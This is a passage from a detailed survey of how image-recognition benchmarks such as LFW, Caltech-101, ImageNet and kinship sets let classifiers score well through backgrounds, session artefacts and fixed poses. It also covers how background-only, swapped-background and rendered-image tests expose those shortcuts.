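Most of the improvement came without new filters. The V1-like model with the extra features scored 68.08% in 2008. In 2009, with the same filters, five more ways of comparing the photographs and learned weights for the six kernels, it scored 78.52%. The other 42 kernels added less than a point. Some of the ten-point gain may come from the photographs, since the 2009 experiment used a version of LFW in which software had already aligned the faces. According to Huang and colleagues, the same alignment raised the score of Nowak and Jurie's system by 1.5 points.

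Precise information about position may have been more useful to the model than a finer description of the stripes. Variant D has nine times as many filters as the original but records their output on a 10 × 10 grid instead of a 30 × 30 grid, so both have 86,400 features. Without the extra features, D scored 73.43% and the original 76.55%. An advantage for precise position makes sense if the faces are nearly always in the same place, but the filters also differ in size, which may have affected the scores.

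The comparison with Wolf, Hassner and Taigman is, if anything, unfair to the V1-like model. Their best system was a hybrid that partly relied on one-shot learning. For each test pair, it trained a small classifier with one of the two faces as the only positive example and a set of training faces as negative examples, then used it to classify the second face. This works because the training faces are certain to show other people. Pinto and his co-authors chose not to use this information. Without one-shot learning, Wolf, Hassner and Taigman's system scored 70.62%.

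The 78.52% score is biased slightly upward because it is the best of eight variants on the official test. To avoid this bias, Huang and colleagues had asked researchers to select models on a separate part of LFW and to use the official test as little as possible, ideally once. The 79.35% score is less affected because it combines all the variants.

Adding the 36 pixel kernels to the 48 V1-like kernels did not raise the score any further. Pinto and his co-authors suggested testing new kinds of features in the same way. A researcher would combine the new feature with the V1-like kernels in MKL, and the V1-like kernels would "soak up" part of what low-level regularities contribute. A score well above that of the V1-like kernels alone would show that the new feature had added something.

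The same paper briefly reports a result on PIE, which has 41,368 photographs of 68 people and systematically varies pose, lighting and expression. The V1-like model with the extra features but without MKL named the right person in 87.9% of cases, against a chance level of 1.5%. Pinto and his co-authors took this as a sign that PIE probably contains low-level regularities too. A simpler reason may be that PIE uses a fixed list of camera positions and lights. If the training photographs include a person from a given camera, the model needs no invariance to recognise that person from the same camera again. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about controlled sets, that a method able to handle five specific poses may fail on arbitrary ones.

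### How the face detector narrowed the set

A model with very little invariance did well on LFW, even though the dataset was supposed to contain the variation of everyday life. This is partly because LFW's makers selected the photographs with the Viola-Jones detector, a program that finds faces by comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. They used a version made for frontal faces, removed the false detections by hand, and cropped and rescaled the remaining faces.

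In their later survey, Huang and colleagues say that most faces in LFW are within 20 degrees of frontal. Cropping around the detector's box had already made the faces similar in position and size, and alignment software removes some of the remaining variation by shifting, rotating and rescaling the pictures. So other programs had removed much of the variation in viewpoint before the V1-like model received the photographs.

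Huang and colleagues used the detector because they wanted LFW to represent one stage of a practical system, in which a detector finds the faces, a second program aligns them and a third recognises them. A recogniser that works on LFW should then also work behind the same detector. The narrow range of views is realistic for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat the score as a measure of face recognition in general. Pinto and his co-authors accepted that an automatic detector was a practical way to collect more than ten thousand faces at a reasonable cost.

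### Which regularities the model used

Pinto and his co-authors considered two explanations for the record score. MKL might have combined the simple features into a robust way of recognising faces, or LFW might contain more low-level regularities than researchers had realised. They favoured the second because the same system's accuracy fell to chance on rendered images of just two faces once position, size and pose varied enough.

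As with Caltech-101, the role of low-level regularities is an inference, and the regularities themselves are not identified. The paper does not report the weights that MKL gave to the different kernels, which might have offered a clue. It says only that the result "raises the possibility" that the gains came from low-level regularities, and it explicitly does not claim that earlier results by other groups were false progress.

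Some of the model's score could come from the faces themselves. When frontal faces are aligned, differences in the eyebrows appear at the same grid points in every pair, so the SVM can learn to use them. These differences are real information about identity, but the SVM can use them at fixed positions only because the framing hardly varies.

Colour is another possible cue. Adding it raised the score of unblurred pixels by 2.3 points, and the gain could come from skin and hair as well as clothing or the lighting at a particular event.

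The surroundings could also have helped, even in the cropped pictures. *LFWcrop Face Dataset* is a version of LFW that keeps little more than the face, created out of concern that systems could exploit correlations between faces and backgrounds. Its box is about 84 × 84 pixels. By that measure, more than two-thirds of the 150 × 150 crop in the 2009 experiment lies outside the face, as does nearly nine-tenths of the full picture.

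### From 79% to the ceiling

By 2011 Cox and Pinto themselves had passed the record, reaching 88.13% by stacking V1-like stages in two or three layers. They generated thousands of such models, kept the best and combined them. In the same year, a system that used many additional labelled faces became one of the first to pass 90%.

Deep neural networks, which learn their features from the training photographs, became the leading systems in 2014. Huang and colleagues survey their progress. Facebook's DeepFace trained on 4 million photographs of 4,000 people and scored 97.35%. A few months later, another group's DeepID2 reached 99.15%. In 2015 Google's FaceNet, trained on 260 million images, scored 99.63%, which is 22 errors in 6,000 pairs. FaceNet was right about five of those pairs, which were mislabeled in LFW. People score 99.2%, helped by already knowing many of the celebrities.

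In 2014 Arashloo and Kittler beat the V1-like model without using any faces from outside LFW, scoring 95.89%. Their system matches corresponding points in the two faces before comparing them, which the V1-like model cannot do. Its score was more than 16 points above the 2009 record, though the matching may not explain the whole gain because the two systems also differ in other ways. LFW therefore had room to measure useful progress above 79%, even if scores below that level were weak evidence of invariance.

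With so few errors left, the benchmark could no longer separate the best systems. Because some labels are wrong, even a perfect system would score only about 99.9%. Huang and colleagues wrote that it was time to ask "What next?" and pointed to newer datasets, though they did not propose withdrawing LFW. One of these datasets, IJB-A, contains images and videos of 500 people whose faces were located by hand to avoid the bias of an automatic detector.

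They also warned that a high score on pairs can hide poor performance on a harder task. Suppose a system has to identify a visitor to a building from a list of 901 people. If its errors are equally common on matched and mismatched pairs, a system that is 99% accurate on pairs will usually match the visitor with the right person, but also with about nine of the other 900. Under the same assumption, the V1-like system would produce about 186 false matches. When researchers ran this kind of test with a million additional faces from the MegaFace set, several systems with high scores on LFW quickly got worse, although FaceNet held up well.

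### How researchers use LFW now

The home page of Labeled Faces in the Wild now carries a warning that the set is not suitable for vetting commercial systems. The set has very few children, hardly anyone over 80 and relatively few women. The page mentions the vendor tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for assessing commercial software.

Researchers still report scores on LFW. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the widely used sets and calls its procedure the de facto standard for testing pairs. Several later sets, such as CPLFW (large differences in pose) and CALFW (large differences in age), use the same procedure with harder photographs, and scores on these are levelling off too.

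The main alternative is the procedure used with the IJB sets, the successors of IJB-A. Researchers fix the share of false matches they will accept, for instance 0.1%, and report how many correct matches the system still finds. This is much more demanding than LFW's single accuracy figure, which treats false matches and missed matches alike and doesn't show how the system would perform if false matches had to be very rare.

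Training sets have become far larger than LFW. The largest training set in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) has 260 million images of 4 million people. LFW's rules forbid training on anyone who appears in the test pairs. That rule is hard to enforce when training images of millions of people are collected from the web and LFW includes many celebrities.

Wu and colleagues built a new set, Eclipse, from police photographs with a plain grey background. Each matched pair shows the same person in one very bright and one very dark photograph, while each mismatched pair shows two people in equally bright or equally dark photographs. A system that relied on a low-level regularity, similar brightness, to identify matched pairs would therefore be wrong nearly every time. Fifteen modern face recognition models scored on average about 11 points lower on Eclipse than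 on CPLFW. Brightness probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Wu and colleagues also used a face recognition model to pick out especially difficult pairs.

The same models did even worse on the set of identical twins, averaging 71.57%, although they scored above 97% on pairs of unrelated people who look alike.

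## Recognising faces and objects from image parts that do not contain them

The V1-like model always received the face together with its surroundings, so its scores do not show whether it used the face, the surroundings or both. A background-only test is a more direct check. A researcher cuts from every photograph a piece that does not contain the face or object, gives the piece the label of the whole photograph, and trains and tests a classifier on the pieces alone. If the classifier beats chance, the pieces contain information about the label that does not come from the appearance of the face or object.

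The score on a background-only test is easier to interpret than the score of a null model, which may still recognise objects a little in standard views. The classifier can be arbitrarily powerful, provided that the image parts contain none of the object. However, the test only shows that the background contains useful information, and a system that receives the whole image may not use it.

### Corners of face photographs

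Shamir ran this test in 2008 on several commonly used face datasets. He cut a small rectangle from one corner of each photograph, chosen so that it contained no face or hair. A program computed 2,633 general image statistics from each rectangle, including brightness histograms, measures of texture, and counts and directions of edges. It computed many of them on both the original pixels and transformed versions such as the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves.

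Most of these statistics are useless for any particular set, so the program weights each one by its Fisher score. In its usual form this is

*F* = (variance of the people's averages) / (variance within one person's pictures).

In the earlier example of ten people photographed in drifting light, the averages run from 102 to 138 in steps of 4 and have a variance of 132, while the variance within a session is 1. Brightness would therefore get a weight of 132. If the light had been the same in all ten sessions, its weight would be close to zero. The program then gives each test rectangle the label of the nearest training rectangle, using a distance in which statistics with a high Fisher score count for more.

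Shamir trained on 80% of each person's pictures, tested on the rest, and averaged the results of 50 random splits.

| Face set | People | Pictures per person | Piece used, in pixels | Share of picture | Chance level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 10 | 20 × 20 | 4% | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 22 | 25 × 200 | 8% | 10% | 94% |
| Indian faces, women | 22 | 11 | 42 × 80 | 18% | 4.5% | 73% |
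| Indian faces, men | 39 | 11 | 42 × 80 | 18% | 2.6% | 58% |
| Essex | 100 | 20 | 42 × 100 | 11% | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 576 | 100 × 300 | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 5 | 100 × 100 | 3% | 0.1% | 13.5% |

Some of these scores are easy to explain. The ORL pieces usually include a bit of clothing, which may be enough to tell 40 people apart. Each person in the Essex set has a different background by design, to test programs that separate faces from backgrounds. The 97% score there is therefore unsurprising, but Essex is still a poor test of face recognition for any system that uses the whole picture.

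Recognition from the JAFFE and Indian pieces is harder to explain, because they show only blank background and look alike to the human eye. In Yale B, the same objects stand behind every face. A slight change in the camera's position from one person to the next would shift those objects in the frame, which might be enough to distinguish ten people.

Accuracy was lowest on Colour FERET, at 13.5%, but that is about 135 times the chance level, and it is low partly because the set contains so many people. With only the first ten people, accuracy rose to about 61%. It was 94% on JAFFE, which also has ten people, but the classifier had about 18 training pictures per person there and only four on FERET.

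Some face recognition systems crop out the background. Shamir argued that this does not fully solve the problem, because artefacts of how a picture was taken can affect the face area too. He also proposed a formula for subtracting the background's contribution from a face recognition score.

### How a session can mark a blank wall

Besides changes in light and focus between sessions, Model and Shamir mention two less obvious causes of such artefacts. The camera's sensor may be warmer when one person or object is photographed than when another is, and different photographers may hold the camera differently.

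A classifier can detect differences between sessions that are too small to see, because it can average over many pixels. Suppose that sensor noise makes the pixels of a blank wall vary independently with a standard deviation of 4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The average of the 400 pixels in a 20 × 20 piece then has a standard error of 4/√400 = 0.2. If the light changes by one grey level between sessions, the shift is invisible to a person but five times the standard error. Sessions can also differ in the amount of noise. A program can estimate the noise level from 400 pixels to within about 3.5%, so it can easily detect a 15% increase caused by a warmer sensor.

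This explanation is plausible, but nobody isolated the cause in the face sets above. If it is correct, the effect should be much weaker in photographs collected from many sources, because pictures of one category would then rarely come from the same session.

### Object sets and neural networks

Model and Shamir tested that prediction on nine object and scene sets with an updated version of the same program, and the sets made in laboratories did give far higher scores. On COIL-100, which contains 100 objects, the program reached 70.6% accuracy from a 20 × 20 piece of each image, against a chance level of 1%. On the web photographs of the PASCAL challenge, it reached 7.6%, against a chance level of 5.3%.

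Most of this is not a background-only test, though, because the pieces came from the centre of each picture and many of them show part of the object. The justification was that a person could not recognise the object from such a small piece, but a patch of a cup's surface still provides information about the cup. The COIL-100 score may therefore depend more on the objects' own brightness and texture than on the session.

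The exception is NEC Animals, which has 60 classes photographed against a standard background. The test on this set also used the bottom right corner, which contained no part of the object. Accuracy was 33.7% with a 20 × 20 piece and 45.5% with a 200 × 200 piece, compared with a chance level of 1.7%.

Even when the pieces showed part of the object, the classifier seems to have learned little that applied to the category in general. Model and Shamir trained it to distinguish pieces of car pictures from pieces of animal pictures in one dataset, then tested it on another. It scored 63% to 73% within a dataset but 48% to 52% across datasets, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

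Later work replaced the hand-made statistics with convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments that Dhar and Shamir published in 2021. A network given only a 20 × 20 pixel corner of each image identified people in a version of Yale B with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 3.57% by chance. On Kvasir, a set of medical endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

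In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) trained the VGG16 network on six image sets, once with the full images and once with only their top left corners.

| Set | Chance level | 20 × 20 corner | Full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet categories) | 10% | 17% | 59% |
| Natural Images | 14.3% | 27.6% | 85% |
| 20 categories of Caltech-256 | 5% | 12.7% | 36.6% |
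| Lung CT scans | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 27.8% | 100% |
| Yale faces | 6.7% | 17.7% | 70% |

All six corner scores are above chance, but probably for different reasons. The corner of a web photograph may show sky or grass, which is a clue to what else is in the picture. The CT scans contain text and traces of medical devices. The COIL-20 score is harder to explain, because the dataset's makers removed the background. A uniformly black corner contains no information, so the score must come either from objects that reach into the corner or from traces of the processing.

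The experiment does not establish Erukude's conclusion that the network relies on hidden background information for its predictions. The network trained on corners had nothing else to learn from, and the network trained on full pictures was never tested on corners. The networks were also not very accurate. VGG16 scored 70% on the Yale faces, where the V1-like model had scored over 99%, so a better-trained network might also learn more from the corners.

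Small traces can also reveal a label in everyday photographs. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) studies COCO, a large set of such photographs, and reports that a classifier could predict the gender label of the person in a picture well above chance from the person's silhouette alone. Another classifier did so from just three numbers, the picture's average red, green and blue values.

### Faces from the same photograph

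Kinship verification means deciding from two pictures of faces whether the people are related, for example as mother and son. Related faces are easy to collect by cropping them from the same family photograph. The unrelated pairs then come from different photographs, so a system can do well by detecting whether two faces come from the same photograph.

In *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets*, Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016) reduced each face picture to two numbers, which gave its average colour without its brightness, and treated pairs with similar colours as related. This method used no training and no features meant to capture kinship, but it performed about as well as the best published methods on the two KinFaceW sets. They recommended that researchers stop using these sets unless they had a compelling reason.

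In *From Same Photo*, Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) measured the effect on five sets. They first collected 24,827 group photographs, containing 145,618 faces, by searching the web for people who were unlikely to be related, with terms such as "business meeting" and "school students". They then trained a neural network to tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. The positive examples were pairs from one photograph, and the negative examples were made by replacing one face with a face from another photograph. On new pairs, the network's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, was about 7%.

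They then ran this detector on the kinship sets and counted a pair of images as related if the detector classified them as coming from the same photograph. They adjusted only the threshold and the crop size to the new data.

| Kinship set | Same-photograph detector | Median published method | Best published method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.8% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
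| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 87.2% | 93.4% | 79.5% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% | not available |

The detector scored higher than people on all four datasets that have a human score, and higher than the median method on two. It could draw on many cues, including shared lighting, blur, colour tone, clothing, camera noise and overlap between the two crops. Age is a subtler cue. When a parent and child appear in the same photograph, the difference between their apparent ages is about the age at which people have children, but it may not be if the pictures come from different decades.

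Dawson and colleagues concluded that existing methods probably capture little real kinship. The evidence is strong on KinFaceW-II, where a typical method did worse than a detector never trained on kinship. It is weaker on Families in the Wild, where the best method was 16 points ahead of the detector. According to *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020), the makers of that dataset designed it with the same-photograph problem in mind.

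The detector may also have learned a little about the faces themselves. People in a school or team photograph tend to be more alike in age and ethnicity than those from unrelated photographs, and relatives usually share their ethnicity too, so some of the detector's success on kinship could come from resemblance. Resemblance is less likely to explain its 90% score on KinFaceW-II. The detector scored 13 points lower on KinFaceW-I, which according to Dawson and colleagues contains fewer pairs from the same photograph.

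### Removing and swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

To find out whether a network trained on whole pictures actually uses the background, one has to change the background and see what happens. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. Chance is 11.1%. They made several altered versions of each picture:

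- In the background-only versions, they covered the box around the object with black or with a repeated strip of the surrounding background.
- In the object-only version, they cut out the object and put it on black.
- In the same-class swap, they put the object on a background from another picture of the same class, for instance a bird on another bird's background.
- In the random swap, they put it on a background from a randomly chosen class.

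Networks trained on whole pictures from the nine classes scored 42% to 46% when tested on backgrounds alone. Unlike the corner classifiers, these networks saw the objects during training, but they still learned a good deal about the backgrounds.

The size of the covered box, however, is still a clue to the object. A network trained only on objects on black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, so a fair baseline for this test may be closer to 23% than to 11%.

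The swaps avoid this problem because both kinds of swapped picture have the same rough edges from the cutting and differ only in whether the new background comes from the object's own class. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds of the same class. For networks trained on the full ImageNet set, with its 1,000 finer categories, the gap was 6 to 14 points. The most accurate of these scored 85.4% with same-class backgrounds and 77.6% with random ones.

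It is not clear why the ImageNet networks depended less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tried training on finer categories, which narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and on more pictures of the same classes, which made no noticeable difference.

For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because they could choose the most misleading background for each object. They also report that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This probably overstates how often the original background was necessary, because a random background can mislead the network and cutting out an object causes some errors of its own.

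Networks with higher ImageNet scores were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020), which tested 32 networks with the object masked, also found that more powerful networks could classify more images from the background alone. A network with a higher background-only score may therefore be better at extracting information from any part of an image, rather than more dependent on backgrounds.

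Training can reduce a network's dependence on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random swaps, its score on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%, and its accuracy on random swaps rose by 17.3 points. It did somewhat worse on the original photographs, as expected if their backgrounds contain useful information.

### A measurement from 2026

The same pattern appears in a larger group of networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a grid of patches) and models trained on both images and text. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes to make 1,137 background scenes.

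With the object removed, six representative models still picked its exact category from ImageNet's 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% for randomly shuffled answers. When the object was shown on a plain or noisy background instead, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The models therefore relied mainly on the object but benefited somewhat from its surroundings.

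The 13.3% may be slightly too high, because Bersch and colleagues filled the holes with a neural network, under human supervision. Xiao and colleagues had avoided this method because such a network might, for example, fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

Bersch and colleagues then placed objects on backgrounds that suited them less and less. They ranked the backgrounds by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent the background's original category and the object's category. From the most to the least similar backgrounds, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, and it fell in all 35 models. The result depends on this measure of similarity, since a ranking based on word meanings produced a different curve. Nature scenes caused most of the decline. Some backgrounds, more often scenes of human life, made an object easier to recognise when it was out of place.

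Researchers could also trace some of the errors in one vision transformer. In these cases, the network had found the right category in many individual patches of the image, but its final answer was wrong. In most of the additional errors on less suitable backgrounds, however, it had found little evidence of the object.

The models the paper names, such as ResNet-50, CLIP and ConvNeXt, came out between 2015 and 2022. The effect may differ in size in the large multimodal systems of 2026.

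### When background is legitimate evidence

A natural objection to all these tests is that using the background is legitimate. People also recognise things from context, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. On this view, a high background-only score shows only that objects tend to appear in predictable settings.

Probability theory supports the objection up to a point. Suppose that a picture shows either a cow or a boat, and that the object's appearance does not depend on the background once its category is known. Then

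odds of cow to boat = (odds given the background) × (how many times likelier the object's appearance is for a cow than for a boat).

If the background is water, a boat might be 20 times as likely as a cow. If the object clearly looks like a cow, its appearance might be 1,000 times as likely for a cow as for a boat, making the odds 50 to 1 in favour of a cow despite the water. In thick fog, the object's appearance might favour a cow by only 5 to 1, and the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of a boat. A system that uses context well should therefore rely on it when the object is unclear, but should rarely be misled by it when the object is in plain view.

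Many objects in the random swaps of Xiao and colleagues were in plain view, yet the networks' accuracy still fell by 6 to 22 points. This suggests that the networks gave backgrounds too much weight for a world in which objects can appear anywhere. That weight may have been about right for the benchmark, however. If almost no cow in the training photographs stands in water, a system has no reason to treat water as only 20-to-1 evidence against a cow.

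Model and Shamir accept that a recogniser may validly use context, but argue that their plain corners contain none. This is convincing for NEC Animals, and for JAFFE in the earlier face tests, because nothing outside the laboratory connects a particular person or object with a slightly darker wall. In web photographs, a patch of sky in the corner does make an aeroplane more likely, so the argument is not convincing there.

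Erukude and colleagues used image filters to try to tell whether a network relies on context or on artefacts of the camera session. They argue that a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail, lowers accuracy when the network relies on context but leaves it unchanged or raises it when the network relies on artefacts. Consistent with this, accuracy on full pictures fell from 59% to 50% on Imagenette and rose from 70% to 80% on the Yale faces. But the Yale test set has only 90 pictures, so the rise represents just nine pictures. On the corners of the Yale pictures, where the artefacts should be easiest to find, they report that accuracy fell slightly, from 17.7% to 16%. The method is therefore not yet a reliable way to tell context from artefacts.

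Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on what the system is for. Dawson and colleagues mention organising family photo albums and finding lost children as possible uses of kinship verification. People in the same family photograph are often related, so the same-photograph cue is real evidence in an album, although album software already has a record of which faces came from which photograph. In the search for a lost child, the child's and parents' faces will usually come from different photographs, so a system that had learned only this cue would be useless.

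## Rendered and controlled images that separate recognition from shortcuts

Swapping the background of a photograph leaves the object in the position, size and pose the photographer chose. A system that relies on the usual views of objects can cope with a new background and still fail when the object moves or turns. To test for this, researchers need to control the view, and rendering the images by computer is an inexpensive way to do so.

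### How a rendered test works

The researcher starts with three-dimensional computer models of objects such as cars and planes, and sets limits on how far the view may differ from a standard one. A program picks a random position, size and rotation within these limits, renders the object and pastes it onto an unrelated background. The researcher trains a system on some of the pictures and tests it on the rest. Then she widens the limits by one step and repeats the procedure.

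At level *L*, the program draws each view parameter *i* from the range

−*L* × *m*ᵢ to +*L* × *m*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is the size of one step and every value in the range is equally likely. The table shows some of the limits that Pinto and colleagues used in their 2011 comparison of published systems, which had levels from 0 to 6. A shift of 100% moves an object by its full width or height, so that it no longer overlaps its old position.

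| View parameter | Cars and planes, level 3 | Cars and planes, level 6 | Faces, level 3 | Faces, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Vertical position | 60% | 120% | 15% | 30% |
| Size | 30% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Rotation in the image plane | 45° | 90° | 22.5° | 45° |
| Rotation in depth | 45° | 90° | 22.5° | 45° |

As the limits widen, a system with invariance should lose accuracy slowly, while one without it should lose accuracy quickly because the effects of the different changes multiply. Even a system with invariance will probably lose some accuracy, because a plane seen head-on shows less of its shape than one seen from the side.

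The V1-like model, with its fixed grid of edge filters, shows why. Suppose a car is 60 pixels wide in a 150-pixel frame, and one feature picks up its vertical rear edge in the standard view. The feature covers 17 pixels, and neighbouring filters differ in direction by 11.25 degrees. At level 1, the car shifts sideways by at most 6 pixels, so the edge always stays within the feature's window. But the car also rotates by up to 15 degrees either way, so the edge is closest to the right filter direction in only 11.25/30 = 37.5% of the pictures. At level 3, the edge is in the window 17/36 = 47% of the time and has the right direction 12.5% of the time, so both hold in about 6% of the pictures. Real filters respond to a wider range of directions, which makes the actual decline gentler, but changes in size and rotation in depth make it steeper.

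Random backgrounds contain no information about the label, so a system can't use them as a shortcut. Rendered images can still contain other shortcuts. If planes cover fewer pixels than cars, for instance, a system could score above chance by measuring the object's area. A rendered test therefore still needs a null model.

### Cars against planes

Pinto and colleagues used the first of these tests in 2008 to find out whether the V1-like model was a good recogniser that everyone had overlooked. They rendered a handful of cars and planes with POV-Ray, a free graphics program, and varied five view parameters together. The backgrounds were white noise, natural scenes, or scrambled scenes that kept only the overall mix of coarse and fine detail. The model trained on 100 pictures per category and was scored on 30 others, with ten random splits.

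This test should have been much easier than Caltech-101, because it had two categories instead of 102 and only a few objects in each. But the V1-like model's accuracy fell rapidly as the views began to vary, eventually to the chance level of 50%. The decline became slightly steeper when Pinto and colleagues added boats and animals.

A lack of training pictures does not explain the failure. With 1,530 training pictures, the same number it had for all 102 categories of Caltech-101 at 15 per category, the model gained only 2.7 percentage points at the fourth level of variation on white noise. Because the training and test pictures vary within the same limits, a model with no invariance could in principle succeed by memorising enough views, but the number it needs grows very fast with the number of parameters. If it needs a separate example for each fifth of each parameter's range, five parameters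 give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations per object.

The model failed because the object itself looked different from one picture to the next. The white noise rules out clutter or misleading scenery as the cause.

Pinto and colleagues recommended that researchers build a test with limited variation, develop systems that can pass it, and then "ratchet" up the difficulty. A fully realistic set of photographs might be so hard at first that no system would make measurable progress on it. They did not want their own test, which used images of cars and planes, to become a new standard benchmark.

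### Two rendered faces

The 2009 study of Labeled Faces in the Wild included a similar test with only two rendered faces. Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox used it to check whether combining many simple comparisons through multiple kernel learning had turned the V1-like features into a robust face recogniser. It had not, since the stronger classifier was also at chance by the fourth level of variation, even though it had set a record on photographs of thousands of people.

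Faces are harder than vehicles in one respect, because all faces have the same basic three-dimensional structure. Turning a head can therefore change the picture more than replacing it with another head in the same pose. The classifier rarely had to deal with such pose changes in Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the faces are nearly frontal.

### Five published systems on the same test

Neither experiment showed how competing models would have performed. A model that matched the V1-like model's score on Caltech-101 could still have been much more invariant. In 2011, Pinto and colleagues therefore tested the five published feature sets from their Caltech-101 comparison on rendered images, along with the V1-like model and raw pixels.

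The five work as follows:

- SIFT describes the directions of edges in small patches. Here the patches were 32 × 32 pixels and lay on a fixed grid.
- PHOW sorts such patches into 300 types and counts how often each type occurs in the whole picture and in smaller and smaller sections of it.
- PHOG does the same kind of counting with the directions of edges.
- Geometric Blur picks 300 points on edges and describes the surroundings of each, with more blur further from the point, so that small distortions matter less.
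- Sparse localized features (SLF) come from Mutch and Lowe, in *Object class recognition and localization using sparse features with limited receptive fields*. The system applies Gabor filters at all positions and sizes, then alternates between matching the result against templates and keeping only the strongest match in a neighbourhood.

SLF tolerates small shifts in position because it keeps the strongest match in each neighbourhood. If a wheel moves slightly left, the best match for "wheel" in that neighbourhood stays about as strong, so the next stage receives nearly the same value.

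The objects were five cars and five planes, shown against more than 2,000 natural scenes. No scene occurred twice in a training or test set, and all pictures were grey so that systems could not use colour to identify the category. Each system trained on 150 pictures per category and then classified 150 others.

SLF clearly beat both baselines. The other four scored no higher than the V1-like model, and some scored below raw pixels. All five had easily beaten raw pixels on Caltech-101 with similar scores, so the large differences between them were not visible on that benchmark's photographs.

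The ranking was fairly stable. Pinto and colleagues repeated the level 3 test with newly drawn pictures, with 450 training pictures per category, with animals and boats in place of cars and planes, and with all four categories together. The rank correlation between these tests, which is 1 when two tests put the systems in the same order, averaged 0.95 and was never below 0.86. The ranking also did not depend much on the exact mixture of shifts and rotations. When they removed one type of variation at a time, the correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.90, though the lowest value was 0.64.

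They also tested each type of variation separately, adjusting its amount so that raw pixels always lost about 10 points. Most systems had the least trouble with shifts in position and more with rotation in depth. SLF followed this pattern, as expected from a design that handles position and size but has no special mechanism for rotation. Anyone trying to improve the system can use this information, which a Caltech-101 accuracy figure cannot provide.

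On faces, most of the published systems again did worse than the V1-like model, and SLF again stood out. PHOW was reasonably good at telling cars from planes but no better than raw pixels at telling faces apart.

### Geometric Blur and natural backgrounds

Geometric Blur did very badly on most of these tests because of the backgrounds, not the objects. It scored high when the objects varied in view just as much but appeared on a plain black background. Natural scenes made the task harder for every system, especially Geometric Blur and PHOW.

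Pinto and colleagues suggest two explanations. Either clutter disrupts Geometric Blur, or the system relies heavily on the background to identify the category. Clutter seems more likely here, because the backgrounds in the training pictures were also random, so the classifier could not have learned to associate them with a category. The system's choice of 300 points also fits this explanation. On a black background they all lie on the object, but in a street scene many of them land on windows, branches and kerbs.

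In Caltech-101, by contrast, points on the background can help because the backgrounds correlate with the categories. A system that places most of its points on the background would lose little accuracy and might even gain some.

### The reply from LeCun and colleagues

Six computer vision researchers published a short response to the original paper in 2008 that contains a testable prediction. They included Pietro Perona, who helped create Caltech-101, and Mutch and Lowe, whose system later performed best.

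LeCun and colleagues objected first that Caltech-101 left out changes of view on purpose. Its makers had a system that already tolerated changes in position, size and pose, and they wanted to test it on what they considered the harder problem of recognising a category whose members differ in shape and texture. The set's website said so, as did three of the five papers that Pinto and colleagues had used for comparison. Recognising specific objects from many angles had been a major topic in the 1980s, and LeCun and colleagues considered the rendered cars and planes part of that older line of work.

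One fair criticism of the rendered tests is that the 2011 version used the same five cars in the training and test pictures, so no system had to recognise an unfamiliar car. These tests measure invariance and very little else, whereas Caltech-101 tests systems on unfamiliar objects but measures little invariance.

However, the purpose of Caltech-101 does not determine what a high score on it means. Leaving out changes of view is harmless as long as every system tested can already handle them. Caltech-101 does not test for this ability, and a researcher who wants a higher score has no reason to keep a mechanism that provides it. The 2011 results suggest that this was a real problem, since four of the five systems handled changes of view no better than a model designed without it.

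LeCun and colleagues also pointed out that several other benchmarks varied position, size and pose, and that researchers had tested most of the criticised systems on more than one benchmark. Pinto and colleagues had listed several of these sets themselves, and Ponce and colleagues had described the uniform poses of Caltech-101 two years earlier, so the field already knew about the issue. Even with these harder sets available, Pinto and his co-authors did not believe in 2011 that anyone had yet tested the leading systems directly and systematically on invariance.

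The prediction that many of the criticised systems "should be capable of dealing fairly well" with the cars and planes held for SLF, the system of two of the signatories. It failed for SIFT, which Lowe had developed, and, on natural backgrounds, for Geometric Blur, which another signatory, Jitendra Malik, had helped to develop.

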